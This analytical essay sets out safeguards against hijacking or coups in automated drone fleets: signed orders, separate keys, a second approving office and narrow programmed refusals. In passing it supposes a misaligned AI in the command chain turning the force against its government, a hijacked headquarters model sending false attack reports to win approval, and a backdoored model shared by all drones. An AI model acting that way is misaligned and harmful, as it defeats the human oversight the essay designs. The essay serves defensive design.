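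In August 1991, members of a KGB special unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Soldiers have also carried out many unlawful orders, so refusal is an unreliable protection. But the possibility of refusal makes a plot riskier even when most people would obey. If a general has to recruit 20 officers and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting him, the chance that nobody does is about 12 percent.

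Automation gradually removes these people. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly with a crewed aircraft and take orders from its crew, replacing human wingmen who might have hesitated. A lead drone could then be given a broad task, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and direct the rest of the swarm. Higher-level machines could later direct several swarms, until one human commanded a force that carried out orders without question. This arrangement is a single point of control, and Torges calls it a single point of failure.

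Three kinds of attacker could exploit this position. An outsider could hack into it. An insider who already held it could stage a coup without recruiting anyone. A misaligned AI system in the chain, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could turn the force against its own government.

Torges argues that the danger grows well before a force is fully automated, because it depends on how few people or machines control enough of the force to decide the outcome. By default, that number falls each time a machine replaces a person. He also expects competition to make restraint difficult, because autonomous systems don't tire and a state whose rival has automated may feel that it must do the same.

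The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* cites the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which the military replaces its missile officers with a computer because some failed to turn their keys in a drill. To a commander, their hesitation looked like a defect. Torges argues that it was also a safeguard, even if the officers were not especially wise or brave, and that someone has to design a replacement for it if the officers are removed.

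### Three safeguards and how they could work

Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from nuclear practice. One is integrity of command, which means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Headquarters could sign each order with a secret key stored in a device that produces signatures but never releases the key. The drones would carry only a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so an enemy who took apart a downed drone could not use what he found to forge orders.

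Containment limits how much of the force any one commander or machine can reach, and avoids weaknesses that the whole force shares. If each group of drones accepts a different key, a stolen key works on only one group.

Soundness of command is a check on orders that are genuine but may be wrong. Torges names two forms of this check, which are requiring more than one party to agree before the force acts and having units reject orders that fail a narrow test, such as legality. For example, a drone could be programmed to require signatures from two separate offices before any attack, and to reject any attack inside its own country unless the legislature had signed an authorisation.

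Hart and Goldwater's report recommended that the people who decide whether the country is under attack remain separate from those who respond. Under the same rule, the model that reports an attack in an automated force could not also order the counterattack. If one model did both, a single false report or hijacking could produce both the reason for a counterattack and the order to launch it.

### A fleet of 1,000 drones

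The table compares three designs for a fleet of 1,000 drones in ten groups of 100, and lists how many drones the attacker can command. In the first design, all the drones accept orders signed with the same key. In the second, each group has its own key, but headquarters controls all ten. In the third, the drones also need a signature from a second office with its own staff, building and computers.

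| What the attacker has | One common key | Ten keys | Ten keys and a second office |
|---|---|---|---|
| One headquarters key | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Control of headquarters, the top node | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A flaw in the signature check that every drone shares | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With ten keys, an attacker who steals one controls at most a tenth of the fleet, and only until the owners revoke the key. If each key has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least one group is 9.6 percent, compared with a 1 percent chance of losing the whole fleet under a common key. The average loss is ten drones a year either way, but the chance of losing half the fleet or more falls from 1 percent to about one in 40 million. That last figure depends on the thefts being independent, which they would not be if all ten keys were kept in the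 same safe.

Separate keys give no protection against someone who controls headquarters, the top node, because headquarters can sign for every group. Moving the keys down to ten group computers would not help if those computers automatically signed whatever headquarters sent, so there has to be a person between headquarters and the drones who can refuse an order.

The second office provides this check against a hacker, a misaligned model at headquarters and a disloyal commander. The zeros in the table depend on that check working. A hijacked headquarters could send the office a convincing but false account of an enemy attack and ask for its signature, so the office needs its own access to the sensors, as SAC had in 1980.

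A flaw shared by all the drones can defeat all of these safeguards. If a programming error makes the drones accept an invalid signature, the attacker doesn't need any keys and can command every drone his signal reaches. Giving five groups a separately written program might limit him to 500 drones, if that program did not share the error. A backdoor in an AI model that all the drones use would have a similar effect even if the signature check were perfect, because the model could carry out a genuine order in the wrong way.

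The share of the fleet that an attacker can capture is not always a good measure of the harm. One hundred drones might matter little in a war but be enough to seize a parliament building. The state would therefore have to consider coups as well as foreign enemies when choosing the size and location of the groups.

### Delay under attack

An extra signature takes time, and military planners are trying to remove delays. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics told a hearing in Washington that AI targeting may already move faster than people can authenticate it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. They also cite the programme's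 claim that it has since reached 5,000 in a single day.

If two people each spent two minutes on each of those 5,000 targets, the checks would take about 333 working hours a day, or 14 officers on duty around the clock. Two minutes is short for a serious review, and ten minutes each would require about 70 officers. For planned strikes on fixed targets, the checks would mainly require more staff. This objection is much stronger for a base with a minute's warning of incoming drones.

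One reply is to give approval before the emergency. Two offices could authorise a base's drones, for the next 24 hours and within ten kilometres, to shoot down anything that attacks the base. The drones would then need no new signature to defend it, and someone who captured headquarters could not use that permission to send them elsewhere. Such instructions may become more important anyway. Lacey (2026) argues in *Humanity’s Last Order* that advanced AI could make war faster than human thought and make the commander's intent, which subordinates receive beforehand, decisive.

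SAC's conduct in 1980 offers another reply. Hart and Goldwater defended the order to start the bombers' engines as prudent because it protected the aircraft and many more decisions were needed before an attack. A drone fleet could likewise take off on one signature but release weapons only on two. This would avoid most of the delay without risking a mistaken strike. In the case of the Chinese ship, preparations also went ahead while officials checked the evidence.

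But the other side may see those preparations and respond. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers could have set off a chain reaction by reacting to the American alert. A US defence official would not rule it out.

### Refusals that an enemy could set off

If drones reject orders to strike hospitals, an enemy can protect an ammunition store by painting a red cross on it. An enemy can also send a false satellite signal to drones that reject attacks inside their own country, so that they wrongly locate an enemy column there. Annett and Giordano ask whether autonomous command systems could apply ethical principles reliably when an adversary interferes with them.

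False refusals are usually less dangerous than a hijacking, because the enemy can stop the drones but not control them. A planned strike can often wait while a person looks again, but a delay may be disastrous for troops who depend on the drones for protection. Designers can reduce the danger by using only narrow tests and requiring evidence that is hard to fake. For example, a painted cross should not be enough to make a drone refuse if maps and earlier photographs show a military depot.

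Somebody must also be able to overrule a false refusal. If the commander can do it alone, the rule won't stop him from staging a coup. If only the legislature can, an invader might destroy the legislature before it can act. An emergency exception for invasions would help, but people planning a coup often claim there is an emergency. The second office from the fleet example may be the best compromise, provided that the commander can't appoint or dismiss its staff.

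The enemy may also interfere just enough to make commanders abandon the rule. After the June 1980 alarms, Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause people to ignore a real one. Similarly, if interference makes drones reject valid orders every week, their commanders will press for the test to be switched off, and the enemy will no longer need to interfere.

Programmed refusals are also a weaker safeguard than human ones because they are less independent. Suppose each of ten human group commanders has a 20 percent chance of refusing an unlawful order. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 89 percent. Ten copies of a model with the same 20 percent chance, given the same order and information, will probably all accept or all refuse, so the chance of any refusal stays near 20 percent. Human officers also influence one another, so 89 percent is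 too high for a real army. Still, a programmed test has to be much more reliable than an individual officer to replace a chain of officers.

### Why would a commander agree?

Torges expects little resistance to integrity and containment, because they protect the commander's control from outsiders and faulty machines. Soundness limits the commander's own power and usually requires the commander's agreement.

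Nuclear history supports this prediction, but in a way that complicates the proposal. Coded locks and two-person crews spread because they kept weapons out of the hands of thieves, allies and rogue officers. Nuclear practice often provides no check on the top leader, which is where Torges's argument most needs one. The US president needs no one else's approval to order a launch. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. The same article argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to delegate important decisions to anyone or anything else.

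A leader might still accept some limits. One who fears a coup by his generals has a reason to require two signatures for any order below his own, though this wouldn't stop him from staging a coup himself. An elected leader may accept more, knowing that a successor from the other party will inherit the same machines. A legislature can also refuse to pay for the fleet unless a second office shares control of it. The legislature's leverage is probably greatest before the force exists, since a leader who already commands a fully automated army needs other people's consent less.

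### From a few large decisions to many small ones

Others besides Torges have looked to nuclear practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting where experts discussed how nuclear lessons could apply to AI. But nuclear forces have rules for a decision that nobody has made since 1945, whereas a drone fleet may fire hundreds of times a day. Crews can guard a missile silo for decades, while drones fly into enemy territory, get shot down and receive new software every few weeks. If officers had to apply a two-person rule 5,000 times a day, both could also start giving approval without checking.

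The nuclear record is less reassuring than the absence of an accidental war suggests. Scott Sagan, a political scientist cited in the National Security Archive's 2012 account, argues that the false alarms revealed deeper organisational failures, and that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape. The alarms might have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. According to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from September 1985, false events were still occurring.

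These objections count against requiring two signatures for every shot, but they are weaker if the rule covers only decisions that could change who controls the force or where it fights. Such decisions include sending more than 200 drones on one mission, entering another country, changing the keys and installing new software. A state might make a few of them a week, and most could wait an hour. Commanders could direct smaller operations under the ordinary access controls that NGC2 needs.

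As with the ambulance orders, the limit has to cover the total number of drones in the air at once. Otherwise, a hijacker could send 199 on each of five missions. Headquarters can't be relied on to count them, because a hijacker there could falsify the total. The second office would have to keep its own count, which requires the drones to report their takeoffs to it directly.
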